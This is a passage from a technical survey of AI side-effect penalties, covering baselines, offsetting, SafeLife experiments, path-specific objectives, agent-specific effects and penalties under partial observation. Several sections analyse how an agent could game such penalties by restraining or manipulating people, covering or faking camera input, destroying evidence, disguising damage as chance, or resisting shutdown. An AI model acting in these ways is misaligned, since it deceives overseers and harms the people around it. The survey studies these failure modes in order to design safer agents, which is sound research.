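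When the agent opens the door, the vase breaks with probability q in the rollout that follows, but it never breaks in the rollout from a noop at home, so the penalty for opening the door is q. Once the agent is outside, a noop would also leave the door open, so leaving it open adds no penalty. Closing it lowers the risk from q to 0, and a measure that counts gains as well as losses adds another penalty of q for this change. The table gives the total penalties. For the baseline from the start, the comparison is made only once, at the end.

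| What the agent does | Stepwise, gains and losses | Stepwise, losses only | Baseline from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opens the door and leaves it open | q | q | q |
| Opens the door and closes it | 2q | q | 0 |

Attainable utility counts gains, so it gives the agent a reason to leave the door open. A measure that counts only losses makes the agent indifferent, so even a slight drawback to closing the door would lead it to leave the door open. Only the baseline from the start favours closing it. In that baseline the agent stays at home and the vase is certain to survive, so the interventional, counterfactual and fresh-sample penalties are all the same. They would differ if something else in the house might break the vase by default.

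Randomness makes the stepwise result worse when the agent learns more after it has acted. Suppose a storm comes on one day in 100 and always breaks the vase if the door is open. Opening the door carries a penalty of 0.01. The agent then sees a storm approaching as it steps outside. Leaving the door open still adds no penalty, while closing it now adds a penalty of 1 if the measure penalizes gains as well as losses. The agent's only penalty for endangering the vase is the original 0.01, which was based on the odds when it opened the door.

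Vika describes a more serious case, in which an agent drives along a straight road towards a red light where a pedestrian is crossing. Once the car is moving, it will run the light and hit the pedestrian if the agent takes a noop. The agent incurs the penalty for the collision when it accelerates, whether or not it later stops. After that, the collision is the default outcome, so braking counts as a departure from it.

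### When the agent should undo its effects

Closing the door, braking at the light and putting the rescued vase back on the conveyor belt are all cases of offsetting, in which the agent undoes something it did earlier. Krakovna and colleagues distinguish these cases by whether the effect is part of the task. The agent should not put the vase back, because saving it was the purpose of taking it off the belt, but it should close the door, which it opened only to get to the store. The stepwise baseline removes the incentive for both kinds of offsetting, and a baseline from the start allows both.

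Krakovna and colleagues recommend the baseline from the start because it penalizes delayed effects more reliably. To prevent harmful offsetting, they rely on the fix mentioned earlier, a task reward for every state where the task remains solved. Lindner and colleagues have three objections to this:

- A reward high enough to prevent offsetting may also be high enough to make the agent ignore the side effects of those states.
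- Some tasks have no distinct finished state, because the agent collects reward throughout.
- An agent that keeps earning reward after finishing has a reason to avoid being switched off.

The second objection limits how widely the recommendation applies, and the third raises a new safety problem, but neither makes the stepwise baseline work any better in the door or red-light examples.

Some proposals fall in between. Vika suggests restarting the baseline only when the agent receives a task reward, which works if rewards are rare and mark real progress. The agent earns nothing for opening the door, so the baseline still starts at home and the agent has a reason to close the door. It is rewarded for taking the vase off the belt, so from then on the vase is off the belt in the baseline too. Naiff and Goel consider comparing a plan with inaction over a fixed window of time. Offsetting within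 a short window is often useful, but undoing an old change can do harm because other people may have come to rely on it. Both proposals also limit the problem of randomness. The agent's run and the baseline share every chance event before the latest restart, so a counterfactual comparison needs a noise model only for what happens afterward.

Lindner and colleagues propose using a causal graph to identify the consequences of reaching the goal. The agent could then undo its other effects. They leave open how to do this for tasks without a goal state.

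### Attainable utility in SafeLife

Wainwright and Eckersley wrote in 2019 that attainable utility and relative reachability needed more research before anyone could apply them to large, changing environments. Turner and colleagues tried attainable utility in SafeLife the following year. Their earlier gridworlds were deterministic and had dozens of states, while SafeLife has billions of states and can include random events.

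Calculating exact Q-values for so many states is impossible, so they trained each agent in stages:

1. The agent acts at random for 100,000 steps. A neural network learns to compress what the agent observes into a single number, and this number becomes the only auxiliary reward.
2. A second network spends a million steps learning the Q-values for that reward.
3. The agent trains for another 3.9 million steps on the task reward minus the penalty, while the penalty weight λ rises from 0.001 to 0.1.

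The penalty compares the learned Q-values of the chosen action and the noop, without rollouts. Turner and colleagues used four tasks, trained agents on sets of eight levels each, and counted only damage to green cells. The table compares the results with those of an agent trained with the same algorithm, PPO, but without a penalty.

| Task | Random spawners | Side effects, relative to no penalty | Task reward, relative to no penalty |
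|---|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, easy | No | 28% | Higher |
| Remove red cells | No | About 75% | About the same |
| Build patterns, more green cells | No | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns | Yes | 39% | 111% |

The method still worked with random spawners. Its agent earned more reward than the one without a penalty, did less than half as much damage and finished in 67% of the time. Even an auxiliary reward made from a random combination of the agent's observations cut side effects by 48% on this task, although it achieved little on the others.

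Part of attainable utility's advantage over the starting-state penalty, which usually left agents with no reward on this task, may come from how it treats reversible changes. Turner and colleagues prove that if an agent can get from each of two states to the other with certainty in at most k steps, the value of any auxiliary reward between 0 and 1 differs between those states by at most (1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ). At the γ of 0.97 they used in SafeLife, this bound is 4.7 for k = 5, while the largest possible difference is 33. Moving a crate that the agent can easily push back therefore adds only a small penalty. The bound doesn't apply if random growth means the agent can't be certain of returning to the earlier state.

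The experiment provides little evidence about interference with random processes. The side-effect score does not count the yellow cells that spawners produce, so an agent could have destroyed all of them without affecting its score. The comparison between tasks is also uneven, because agents on the spawner task first trained for two million steps on levels without spawners. All the agents were tested on their training levels.

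The benefit was smaller in a separate set of runs on the easy building task, where the same settings left just over half of the side effects, rather than 28%, with 98% of the reward. The method was also sensitive to its settings. At λ = 0.5 the agent became more cautious, and at higher values it stopped moving entirely. Using four or eight auxiliary rewards instead of one gave worse results, which surprised Turner and colleagues because more rewards had helped in the gridworlds. Errors in the learned Q-values may contribute to both effects, because they can add to the penalty for any action except the noop, whose penalty is always 0.

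Turner and colleagues did not test the navigation levels, where the agent has to choose between fragile green patterns and random yellow ones that regrow. A later paper, *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, keeps the form of the penalty but replaces the Q-values with scores from overseers such as smaller AI models. Its tests on code editing and text-based games measured how well those overseers restrained an agent, but did not measure whether the agent left random events alone.

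## Effects that pass through people and other agents

So far, this report has treated the behaviour of the person in the room with the vase as a matter of chance. The agent can block the person but can't change what they set out to do. Real people react to what an agent does, so the designer has to decide how the baseline handles their reactions. If the designer treats people's behaviour as noise, everyone does the same in the baseline run as in the actual one. If it counts as an effect of the agent's actions, people's behaviour changes when those actions change, and the agent incurs a penalty for the result.

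A structural causal model can represent a person like any other variable. Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Agent-Specific Effects*, write the action of decision-maker i at time t as

Aᵢ,ₜ = fᵢ(sₜ, Uᵢ,ₜ)

Here sₜ is the situation, including whatever the agent has done to it, and Uᵢ,ₜ is random variation in the person, such as a mood or a whim. The agent can influence the person's action through sₜ but can't influence Uᵢ,ₜ.

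### A person who moves the vase

Suppose the agent has to park a trolley beside the shelf where the vase stands. The vase doesn't break while it stays on the shelf, but a person may move it to a windowsill, where the wind knocks it over half the time. The person's noise term is uniform between 0 and 1. Without the trolley, the person moves the vase when the term is below 0.1, because the flowers need light. With the trolley, they move it when the term is below 0.6, because they worry that the trolley will hit the shelf.

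The penalty is again 1 if the vase is broken in only one of the two runs, and the runs share all their noise. The table gives the average penalty under each rule for the person's behaviour.

| What the agent does | Chance that the vase breaks | Penalty if the person reacts to the situation in each run | Penalty if the baseline repeats the person's actual behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (baseline) | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
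| Parks the trolley | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Locks the person out, then parks | 0 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Parks and persuades the person to use the windowsill | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0 |

The trolley changes what the person does in half of all cases, and the wind breaks the vase in half of those, which gives the 0.25. An agent that incurs this penalty does better by locking the person out first. If the baseline repeats the person's behaviour instead, the agent has no reason to lock anyone out, but it can get the person to do anything without a penalty.

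Neither problem counts as interference under the formal definition, because doing nothing has a penalty of 0 under both rules. The agent prefers to lock the door only because it has a trolley to park.

The designer also has to decide what counts as the person's behaviour. In the original example, the agent gets no penalty for blocking the person if the baseline repeats the fact that they never touched the vase, as discussed under pre-emption. The baseline could instead repeat only the person's decision to cross the room. Physically blocking the person doesn't change that decision, so the agent gets the usual penalty of 0.10. But if the agent talks the person out of crossing, the decision changes and the penalty is 0 again.

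### The clinginess dilemma

Turner described the dilemma in a 2018 post, *Overcoming Clinginess in Impact Measures*. An agent is clingy if it avoids certain effects itself and also prevents other people from causing them. In one of Turner's examples, an agent pushes a vase to the left and a person then decides to break it, which they could do only because of the push. If impact is measured against a world where the agent did nothing, the broken vase counts against the agent. An agent penalized for everything people do in response to its actions has a reason to take away their freedom to respond.

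Turner's remedy was an early stepwise comparison. At every step, the agent compares the effects of acting with those of doing nothing from then on, and lets people adapt in both cases. An effect counts only if it also appears in the final outcome, so an agent that pushes a vase off a table and catches it gets no penalty. Turner concluded that this removes clinginess but assumes that nobody can corrupt the person. Without that assumption, an agent could avoid the penalty by threatening someone into doing the damage. Turner saw no way, without a value judgement, to distinguish a person who breaks a vase at gunpoint from one who simply decides to break it after something the agent did.

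In a reply to the post, Krakovna doubted that penalizing an agent for people's reactions must lead it to restrain them, because keeping people in stasis is itself a large effect. Such a penalty might instead encourage the agent to avoid undue influence. In the trolley example, locking the door reduces the penalty from 0.25 to 0.05. If the deviation measure adds an amount k for keeping someone out of a room they would have entered, locking the door lowers the total penalty only when k is below 0.20. Turner answered that it was unclear how to count restraining people as an effect without giving the agent a strong incentive to offset.

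Krakovna described the trade-off differently, as one between offsetting and manipulation. An inaction baseline from the start penalizes damage done through other people but allows offsetting. A stepwise baseline prevents offsetting but lets the agent act through people, because their later reactions become part of the baseline. Krakovna also suggested that any part of the environment that responds to the agent should be treated the same way people are.

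When the stepwise baseline uses inaction rollouts, the agent receives a penalty of 0.25 for parking the trolley, because the simulation includes the person's later reaction. Locking the door afterwards no longer reduces the penalty, and it adds 0.30 if the measure counts gains, because preventing the damage is now a departure from the default, as with the open front door. But if the agent locks the door before it parks, it receives a penalty of 0.05 for the lock and none for the trolley. The agent therefore still has an incentive to restrain people in advance, though not after provoking them.

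### Leaving out some causal paths

Both sides of the dilemma assume that the designer decides whether the penalty counts people's reactions but leaves the task reward unchanged. With path-specific effects, which Pearl defined in 2001, the designer can exclude those reactions from both the penalty and the reward.

The designer draws the causal graph and selects some of its arrows. Along the selected arrows, each variable responds to the agent's action a. Along the others, it responds as if the agent had taken a default action ā, with the same noise. In the trolley example, the agent's effect on the vase along the path through the person is 0.25. Its effect along the direct path is 0, because the agent never touches the vase.

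This calculation uses a natural intervention, which sets the person's action to what it would have been under ā. This value depends on the noise, unlike the fixed value in do(A = nothing), so someone who would have moved the vase to give the flowers light still moves it.

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) uses this to design an agent's objective. The paper calls a part of the state delicate if, like a person's political beliefs, it is hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate. The agent maximizes the return that action a would bring if the delicate part developed as it would have under ā.

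If the person's behaviour is the delicate part, locking the door no longer lowers the agent's penalty, because the penalty is calculated as if the person came in anyway. The agent also gets no credit for speeding up the task by persuading them, so it has no reason to restrain people or to use them. It can still cause damage that it has no incentive to cause. The trolley still frightens people into moving the vase, and the objective doesn't count the extra 25% of broken vases. The agent also earns nothing for harmless influence, such as asking a colleague to open a door, unless the designer excludes that influence from the delicate part.

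Farquhar and colleagues tested the idea in a small environment where an agent tries to reach an ice cream. The long route gives a reward of 1. The short route gives 10, but a person is standing on it, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in and collects 10. The path-specific agent plans as if the person will stay where they are, so it takes the long route. If the person ends up in the river for some other reason, it takes the short route. In a second version, the path-specific agent took a random action 10% of the time and sometimes pushed the person in by accident. The evaluation subtracted 11 for pushing the person, a penalty that was absent from training. The path-specific agent averaged 0.9 with random actions and 1 without them, while the ordinary agent averaged −1.

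Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on a simulated recommender system, treating users' preferences as delicate. Users grew more interested in whatever topics they saw, so a system could raise its click rate by making their tastes more predictable. Over 100 random seeds, the method slowed the drift in preferences without much loss of accuracy, but didn't stop it. Even recommending topics at random caused some drift. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that removing the incentive is enough only if the delicate part is stable, meaning that actions not aimed at it seldom do harm, and they know of no general way to prove that it is. People's behaviour in the trolley example is clearly not stable.

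Except for effects one step ahead, no experiment can measure these path-specific effects, because a later state can lie on both a selected path and an excluded one. The calculation then requires that state to have two different values in the same run. Farquhar and colleagues therefore estimate the delicate part's default behaviour by simulating a trusted policy, by using a rule for how that part usually changes, or by freezing it at its present value. The simulation may draw new noise, but unlike a fresh-sample baseline, it doesn't give the agent a reason to suppress chance. This is because the agent's return depends only on the simulated behaviour, which the agent can't influence, and not on how closely the actual behaviour matches it.

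### Effects through one particular agent

When several decision-makers act in turn, selecting arrows in a causal diagram can give the wrong answer. Triantafyllou and colleagues consider an AI that recommends treatments and a clinician who can override them. They ask how much of the effect of a different recommendation would have come from the clinician's response.

Suppose the clinician ignores the recommendations and overrides the AI whenever the patient is in a critical state. A different treatment at the first step could change the patient's condition, and so change when the clinician overrides the AI. But if the calculation lets the recommendation affect the outcome only through the clinician's reaction to it, the patient's condition is held fixed and the measured effect is always 0. Letting the treatment affect the patient as well fixes this, but then the measured effect can be positive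 even for a clinician who never overrides the AI, because it includes the benefit of the treatment itself.

The **agent-specific effect** avoids both errors by using three runs with the same noise. Let N be the set of decision-makers whose influence is in question.

1. In the first run, the action at time t is the alternative a, and everyone responds naturally.
2. In the second, it is the reference action a₀, and everyone again responds naturally. If the question is about an actual event, this is the run that took place.
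3. In the third, the action is a₀, but from then on everyone in N does what they did in the first run. Everyone else does what they did in the second.

The effect on an outcome y is the probability of y in the third run minus its probability in the second. Ordinary path-specific effects compare only two worlds, so they can't express this effect.

In the trolley example, a is parking and a₀ is doing nothing. In the third run there is no trolley, but the person behaves as if there were one, which raises the probability that the vase breaks from 5% to 30%. The person-specific effect is therefore 0.25, so all of the trolley's effect on the vase passes through the person. This number measures the effect that the designer could count against the agent or exempt, but choosing between the two is still a value judgement.

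Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that, in general, neither observation nor experiment can determine the agent-specific effect if the outcome comes more than one step after the action. The effect becomes identifiable under **noise monotonicity**, which means that each variable's values have a fixed order and a higher noise value never leads to a lower-ranked value, whatever the variable's causes are. The behavior of the person with the vase satisfies this, since anyone who would move it without a trolley would also move it with one. If instead the people who want light for the flowers were the ones who aren't afraid of trolleys, the trolley would change what the person does in 70% of cases rather than 50%. The breakage rates would be the same, but the counterfactual penalty for parking would be 0.35.

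As with the Gumbel-max model, a noise-monotonic model exists for every such decision process, so data can't refute the assumption. In a test where the true model was known, assuming the wrong order often caused large errors.

### The sepsis simulator

Triantafyllou and colleagues applied the measure to a two-agent version of Oberst and Sontag's sepsis simulator. In each of up to 20 rounds, the AI recommends one of eight treatments and the clinician accepts or overrides it. A trust parameter between 0 and 1 sets how readily the clinician accepts. The AI learned its policy from slightly wrong transition probabilities, so it makes mistakes that the clinician can correct.

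For each trust level, they took 100 runs in which treatment failed and searched for single actions, by either party, that would have given at least an 80% chance of avoiding the failure. They found 9,197 such alternative actions. At a trust level of 0.6, close to 40% of the AI's alternative actions had a clinician-specific effect above 0.75, meaning that a different recommendation would have helped largely because the clinician would then have acted differently.

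As trust rose, the average clinician-specific effect fell, reaching 0 when the clinician accepted everything. The path-specific measure stayed positive even then. This supports the three-run definition, since a clinician who never overrides can't pass on any influence. The trend also held under five other randomly chosen orders for noise monotonicity. The 40% applies only to failed treatments that one action would probably have saved, so it is not an estimate for ordinary decisions.

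### Dividing an effect between people and the environment

Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, go on to divide the whole effect of an action into a part that passes through later decisions and a part that passes through changes in the state. Let b be the actions everyone takes after a, and b₀ the actions they take after a₀. Write Y(a₀, b) for the average outcome if the state responds to a₀ but everyone then acts as they would after a. Adding and subtracting this term gives

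Y(a, b) − Y(a₀, b₀) = [Y(a₀, b) − Y(a₀, b₀)] + [Y(a, b) − Y(a₀, b)]

The first bracket is the agent-specific effect through all decision-makers. The second is the effect through the state when everyone already acts as they would after a.

In one simulated case, a patient's treatment failed after the clinician followed the AI's advice at step 10. If the clinician had given vasopressors instead of mechanical ventilation, the treatment would have had an 82% chance of success. Of this effect, 45.6% passes through the later decisions of the clinician and the AI, and 54.4% through the patient's condition.

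Dividing the 45.6% between the two decision-makers requires another rule, because their separate effects may not add up to the joint effect. Across 8,728 alternative actions from 600 failed treatments, the discrepancy reached 95%. Triantafyllou and colleagues use the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages what each party adds across every order in which the parties could join. In the example, the AI's later responses account for 26.5% of the total effect and the clinician's for 19.1%. Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest assigning the clinician 73.5% of the blame, instead of all of it, if the clinician could not have foreseen how the AI would respond.

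The division is less useful for deciding how much to penalize an agent, because it depends on which effect is measured first. Suppose an agent noisily removes the guard rail from a shelf, and the noise startles the person into grabbing at the vase. The vase falls only if the person grabs at it and the rail is gone. The formula above measures the person's reaction first, with the rail still in place, so the reaction contributes 0 and the missing rail contributes 1. Measuring the missing rail first, with the person behaving as before, would be just as consistent, but then the rail contributes 0 and the reaction contributes 1. A designer who exempts effects that pass through people would penalize the agent for the whole vase under the first order and for nothing under the second.

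### Impact incentives

A causal influence diagram is a graph that a designer can use when they know which variables affect which, but not by how much. An arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly influences the second. The diagram marks one variable as the agent's decision D and one or more as its utility U.

*Agent Incentives* (2021) defines an instrumental control incentive on a variable X, which requires that controlling X be both useful to the agent and possible for it. The second condition excludes cases like the chess example in Carey, Langlois and colleagues' *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (2020), where a program would gain from its opponent's immediate resignation but may have no way to cause it. A graph allows a control incentive on X exactly when a directed path runs from the agent's decision D through X to its utility U.

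Side effects need a different concept, because the agent gains nothing from them. Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, defines an **impact incentive** on X, relative to a baseline policy π′, a distance δ and a threshold c above 0. It exists if every optimal policy π moves X more than c away from its baseline value:

E[δ(X(π, u), X(π′, u))] > c

The left-hand side is a counterfactual penalty. In the trolley example, if parking beside the shelf is the only way to earn the reward, there is an impact incentive on the vase for any c below 0.25.

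A graph allows an impact incentive on X exactly when D has a directed path to X and a directed path to some utility. The second path need not pass through X. If D has no path to X, the agent can't change X. If D has no path to any utility, every policy is optimal, including the baseline policy, which has no impact. If both paths exist, we can build a model that copies D along each of them, and in that model the best decision changes X.

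Together, the two criteria distinguish what an agent has reason to influence from what it merely affects. Without a side-effect penalty, no path runs from the trolley agent's decision through the vase to its reward, so the agent has only an impact incentive on the vase, not a control incentive. A recommender can likewise have only an impact incentive on people's opinions if the videos that change those opinions are also the ones people already wanted to watch.

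The graph can rule out an incentive, but it can't establish that one exists. If the agent could earn the same reward by parking across the room, the graph would be the same, but one optimal policy would leave the vase alone, so there would be no impact incentive. The graph also doesn't show how strong an incentive is, which, as Carey points out, depends on the strength of the causal relationships. If the trolley raised the chance that the person moves the vase from 10% to 10.01% instead of to 60%, the arrows would be the same, but the penalty would be 0.00005 instead of 0.25.

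An impact penalty becomes part of the agent's utility, which adds a path to the graph and gives the agent a control incentive on the variable the penalty is meant to protect. For the trolley, this path runs from the decision through the person and the vase to the penalty. The agent therefore also has a reason to control the person, which is why locking the door becomes worthwhile.

Carey recommends a path-specific objective when the concern is deliberate manipulation, and an impact penalty when the variable should stay close to a known value whatever the cause. The example of the second case is a recommender that protects its users from politically extreme content made by others. The penalty works here only if the baseline excludes that content's influence. If users would see the content by default, suppressing it departs from the baseline, so the penalty discourages that protection.

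## When the agent cannot see the whole state

Every penalty so far assumes that someone can tell which state the environment is in. But a household robot has only its sensor readings, and its sensors may miss a vase in a dark room. The standard model for this situation is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which adds observations to the ordinary process. After action a leads to state s′, the agent receives observation o with probability O(o | s′, a), but doesn't see s′ itself.

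The agent has only its history to go on, meaning the sequence of its past actions and observations. From the history it can work out a belief state b, which gives the probability of every possible state. *Entropy-regularized Point-based Value Iteration* (2024) uses the standard update, which follows from Bayes' rule:

b′(s′) ∝ O(o | s′, a) · Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) · b(s)

T is the transition probability, and ∝ means that the results must still be scaled to add up to 1. The sum predicts the new state, and the factor O then gives more weight to states in which the observation was likely. *Achieving Õ(√T) Regret in Average-Reward POMDPs with Known Observation Models* (2025) notes that, from the agent's point of view, the process is an ordinary Markov decision process whose states are beliefs.

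A designer can therefore compare hidden states with the baseline, or the agent's beliefs, or its raw observations.

### A dark room

A human walks through a dark room and breaks a vase with probability 0.1. The agent's task takes it through the same room, where it independently breaks the vase with probability 0.05. By default, the agent stays where it is.

If the agent crosses, the vase ends up broken with probability 1 − 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.145. The probability that the agent breaks a vase the human would have left intact is 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045. The expected penalty on the hidden state is therefore 0.045, whether the baseline is interventional or counterfactual.

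Suppose someone finds the vase broken after the agent crosses. The chance that it would be intact without the agent is 0.045/0.145, or about 31%. This is the right number for judging that crossing after the fact, while 0.045 is the right number for deciding whether to cross. Averaged over broken and intact outcomes, the after-the-fact penalty matches the 0.045, because an intact vase carries no penalty and 0.145 × 0.31 ≈ 0.045. The 31% assumes that the agent never saves a vase by crossing. Without that assumption, the breakage rates are consistent with anything from 31% to 100%.

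Suppose the agent can switch on a lamp after the human has left, and the lamp has no effect on the vase. In the baseline, the agent stands still in the dark. The designer could compare the hidden state, the agent's belief or its observation with the baseline, and the table gives the average penalty for each. The hidden-state penalty is 1 if the vase is broken in only one of the two runs. The belief penalty is the change in the agent's probability that the vase is intact from its baseline value of 0.9. The observation penalty is 1 if the camera image differs from the black baseline image.

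| What the agent does | Hidden state | Belief | Observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays, lamp off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stays, lamp on | 0 | 0.18 | 1 |
| Crosses, lamp off | 0.045 | 0.045 | 0 |
| Crosses, lamp on | 0.045 | 0.216 | 1 |

The belief penalty is higher for standing still and looking than for crossing in the dark. When the agent looks, the probability it assigns to the vase being intact jumps from 0.9 to either 1 or 0, and the penalty counts that jump as an impact, so an agent that has to cross will leave the lamp off. The observation penalty is worse, because it lets the agent break vases without penalty as long as nobody switches on a light.

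If the lamp is on by default, the agent has a reason to tamper with the camera. Smashing the vase changes the image whenever the human would have left the vase intact, so the observation penalty is 0.90. The agent can reduce this to 0.10 by taping a photograph of an intact vase over the lens, because the image then differs from the default only when the human would have broken the vase. If the penalty counts only losses, a lens cap is enough to avoid it, because a black image never shows a broken vase.

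One repair for the belief penalty is to compare predictions made before the agent looks, averaged over everything it might see. The lamp then makes no difference, but the agent can still lower its penalty by not looking before it acts. In the room with two tables, moving the vase leaves its chance of breaking at 10%. An agent that moves it without checking which way the person is heading predicts no change, so its penalty is 0. If it checks first and then moves the vase anyway, it knows when the move will save the vase or cause it to break, and the average penalty is 0.20. The counterfactual penalty on the hidden state is 0.20 in both cases.

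A classic result in decision theory is that more information never lowers the best reward a single agent can achieve, since the agent can always ignore what it learns. This holds when the reward depends on states and actions. A belief penalty makes the reward also depend on what the agent knows, so the agent can get a higher reward by knowing less.

### An attainable-utility penalty on beliefs

Nayebi's version of attainable utility has this problem. It uses k auxiliary rewards u₁, …, uₖ, each between 0 and 1, and compares their averages under the belief b before acting and the belief b′ afterwards:

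(1/k) · Σᵢ |E_b[uᵢ(S)] − E_b′[uᵢ(S)]|

The setting is an off-switch game, in which an assistant proposes an action and a human either approves it or switches the assistant off. The assistant uses the human's reply to form the later belief. Suppose the assistant offers to sweep up broken pieces. The human can see the floor and agrees only if the vase is broken, so the assistant learns from the reply whether it is. If the auxiliary reward is 1 for an intact vase, the average penalty is 0.18, although neither asking nor sweeping affects the vase.

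Nayebi's assistant would ask anyway, because its objective gives more weight to waiting for approval than to low impact. This priority matters because, according to a result Nayebi cites, an ordinary reward-maximizing assistant can become less likely to wait when the human has more information. But looking around the room to do the task better gets no such priority, because the task has the lowest weight.

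The choice of baseline causes a separate problem. Nayebi compares each action with a symbolic inaction that leaves the world unchanged, which works like a starting-state baseline. If the vase is intact and a visitor is about to come in, the penalty is again 0.1 for doing nothing and 0 for blocking the visitor.

### Interference for an agent with a limited view

The original definition of interference compares the no-reward values of policies from the start. For an agent that knows only its history, it can be restated as follows. Let W(π | h) be the average auxiliary reward, discounted and added up, that policy π collects after history h. There is an interference incentive if, after some history h that the baseline policy π′ can produce, some policy π has

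W(π | h) > W(π′ | h)

Both policies must choose their actions from the history alone.

This definition is equivalent to the averaged one. If π does better than π′ after h, an agent can follow π′ until h occurs and then switch to π, and this combined policy beats π′ from the start. Conversely, a policy that beats π′ from the start does better after the empty history, which the definition also covers. The definition excludes histories that cannot occur under π′. For example, an agent that has blocked a person and felt a bump may want to break the vase, but doing so would be offsetting.

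The averaged definition still works under partial observation, and an agent that sees less is easier to keep from interfering. Limiting what an agent sees removes rival policies, so an auxiliary reward that is safe for an agent that sees more is also safe for one that sees less, provided that the reward depends on hidden states and both agents can carry out π′. The converse is false. The earlier reward, which gives 1 for an intact vase and subtracts 0.2 for blocking, is safe for an agent that can't tell when the vase is in danger. But if the agent hears footsteps and puts the risk to the vase at 30%, it expects 0.7 from doing nothing and 0.8 from blocking, so it blocks.

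The per-seed definition also still applies, but it ignores what the agent can see. Once the seed is fixed, a policy can produce any possible course of events by carrying out a fixed list of actions, without observing anything. The definition therefore applies the same test to a blind agent as to an all-seeing one, and can rule out rewards that a blind agent has no way to exploit.

The per-seed proof for the future-task reward still works if the seed includes the sensor noise. An agent that follows the baseline policy then sees exactly what the reference agent sees and takes the same route to the goal. If the two agents had separate sensor noise, one might take a wrong turn and keep the other waiting, which would again give the agent a reason to depart from the baseline.

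The belief penalty can fail both versions. Suppose the lamp is on by default and the designer sets the baseline belief to the advance prediction of 0.9. Doing nothing has an average penalty of 0.18 and switching off the lamp has a penalty of 0, so an agent with no task would switch it off. This incentive disappears if the penalty instead compares the agent's belief with the one it would have had by default in the same run, with the same sensor noise.

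### An evaluator who sees more

Suppose an outside evaluator can see from a second camera who hit the vase. The evaluator gives a penalty of 1 to the 31% of crossings ending with a broken vase in which the human would have left it intact, and 0 to the rest of those crossings. If the evaluator draws the right conclusions, the average penalty stays the same, and so do the agent's incentives. The same is true of any counterfactual penalty judged after the fact.

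This condition matters when the agent can influence what the evaluator sees. Suppose the agent covers the second camera and smashes the vase on purpose. The correct penalty is 0.90, the chance that the human would have spared the vase. An evaluator who finds the pieces and assumes an ordinary crossing would assign a penalty of only 0.31. An evaluator who knows the agent's policy would still assign 0.90.

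*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) proves a general version of this last point. When an assistant hides information, a human who knows its policy and the rules of the environment is less certain about the state, but can still form probabilities that are not systematically wrong.

An action is observation-interfering if another action would have the same effect on the state and the immediate reward but give the human a more informative signal. One signal is more informative than another if you could produce the other by adding noise to it, without knowing the state. Observation interference is different from interference with the default course of events, although covering a camera can be both.

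Penalizing all such hiding would discourage some helpful behavior. Emmons and colleagues show that even an assistant that shares the human's goals must sometimes hide information to act optimally. In one example, a human picks a version of a software package from a list. Only the assistant knows which versions work with the rest of the system, and it can't send messages. Its best policy is to remove the incompatible versions from the list. Each removal hides something, but a human who knows the policy learns more from the shortened list than from the full one. They also prove that at least one best pair of human and assistant policies never hides information, if hiding is judged by what a human who knows the assistant's whole policy can learn.

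That result assumes the human responds optimally. In another example, the better of two command options is worth either 1 or 7, and the worse one is worth 0. A long manual gives the exact values, while a short summary shows only which option is better. If the human makes more mistakes when the options seem close in value, the summary can lead to better choices. With the error model that Emmons and colleagues use, the average result is about 3.93 with the summary and 3.86 with the manual.

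Unlike the counterfactual penalty, an interventional one can depend on whose information the designer uses, as in the room with two tables.

### Impact as detectability

Armstrong and Levinstein propose a measure of impact that explicitly depends on an observer. If nobody today can tell whether a particular person lived in nineteenth-century London, that person probably had little impact. By the same reasoning, an AI has a low impact if a later observer can't tell whether anyone switched it on.

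They use two ways of estimating probabilities. P′ belongs to the AI and has limited computing power, while P is an idealized version without limits. The AI uses P′ to guess what P would conclude from the state of the world at some later time, perhaps 50 years on. As before, X means that the AI starts and ¬X that it stays off. If g is the later evidence and b is background knowledge, the simplest measure is

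R = E′|P(g | X, b) − P(g | ¬X, b)|

E′ is an average by the AI's own estimate. An unlimited observer with all the evidence might always detect the AI, however careful it was, so Armstrong and Levinstein also consider giving the observer a random share ρ of the evidence. R is then the smallest ρ at which the expected ratio between the two probabilities, in either direction, exceeds 10. This R is larger when the AI is harder to detect, so the formula U = u − μR would penalize an AI for being discreet. A designer would have to use something like 1 − R as the penalty instead.

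Suppose the evidence consists of independent records from dark rooms, each saying only whether the vase broke. By default, 10% do. The expected ratio passes 10 after

- 104 records if the AI crosses every room, which raises the rate to 14.5%;
- 22 records if it blocks every visitor;
- 2 records if it smashes every vase.

With 1,000 records in total, R is 0.104, 0.022 and 0.002.

An observer with better evidence or more computing power would get different results. If the pieces show whether a foot or a robot's wheel broke the vase, the expected ratio for crossing is infinite after a single record, because no wheel would have hit the vase without the AI. An AI could also block every visitor and use a cipher to choose 10% of the vases to break. An observer who can't break the cipher would see an ordinary accident rate, while one with unlimited computing power would eventually notice the pattern.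 If the observer is too weak, the AI can do damage that looks like chance, but if the observer is too strong, almost any action reveals the AI's presence and the penalty no longer separates harmless actions from harmful ones.

The measure also gives the AI a reason to destroy evidence. A good observer would notice the gap in the records, so this tactic too works best against a weak observer.

### Responsibility when agents see different things

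In a decentralized POMDP, several agents act in the same environment and each receives its own observations. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022), in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, turn this into a structural causal model. Agent i has an information state Iᵢ, which is whatever it uses from its history to make decisions. Each line has its own function g and independent noise U:

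- Sₜ = g(Sₜ₋₁, Aₜ₋₁, U) for the state;
- Oₜ = g(Sₜ, U) for the observations;
- Iᵢ,ₜ = g(Iᵢ,ₜ₋₁, Aᵢ,ₜ₋₁, Oᵢ,ₜ, U) for what agent i knows;
- Aᵢ,ₜ = g(Iᵢ,ₜ, U) for what it does.

Changing one agent's action while holding the random noise fixed shows what the other agents would have seen and done instead. Agent-specific effects measure how much of an effect passes through a particular agent's decisions, whereas the question here is which actions caused a particular outcome.

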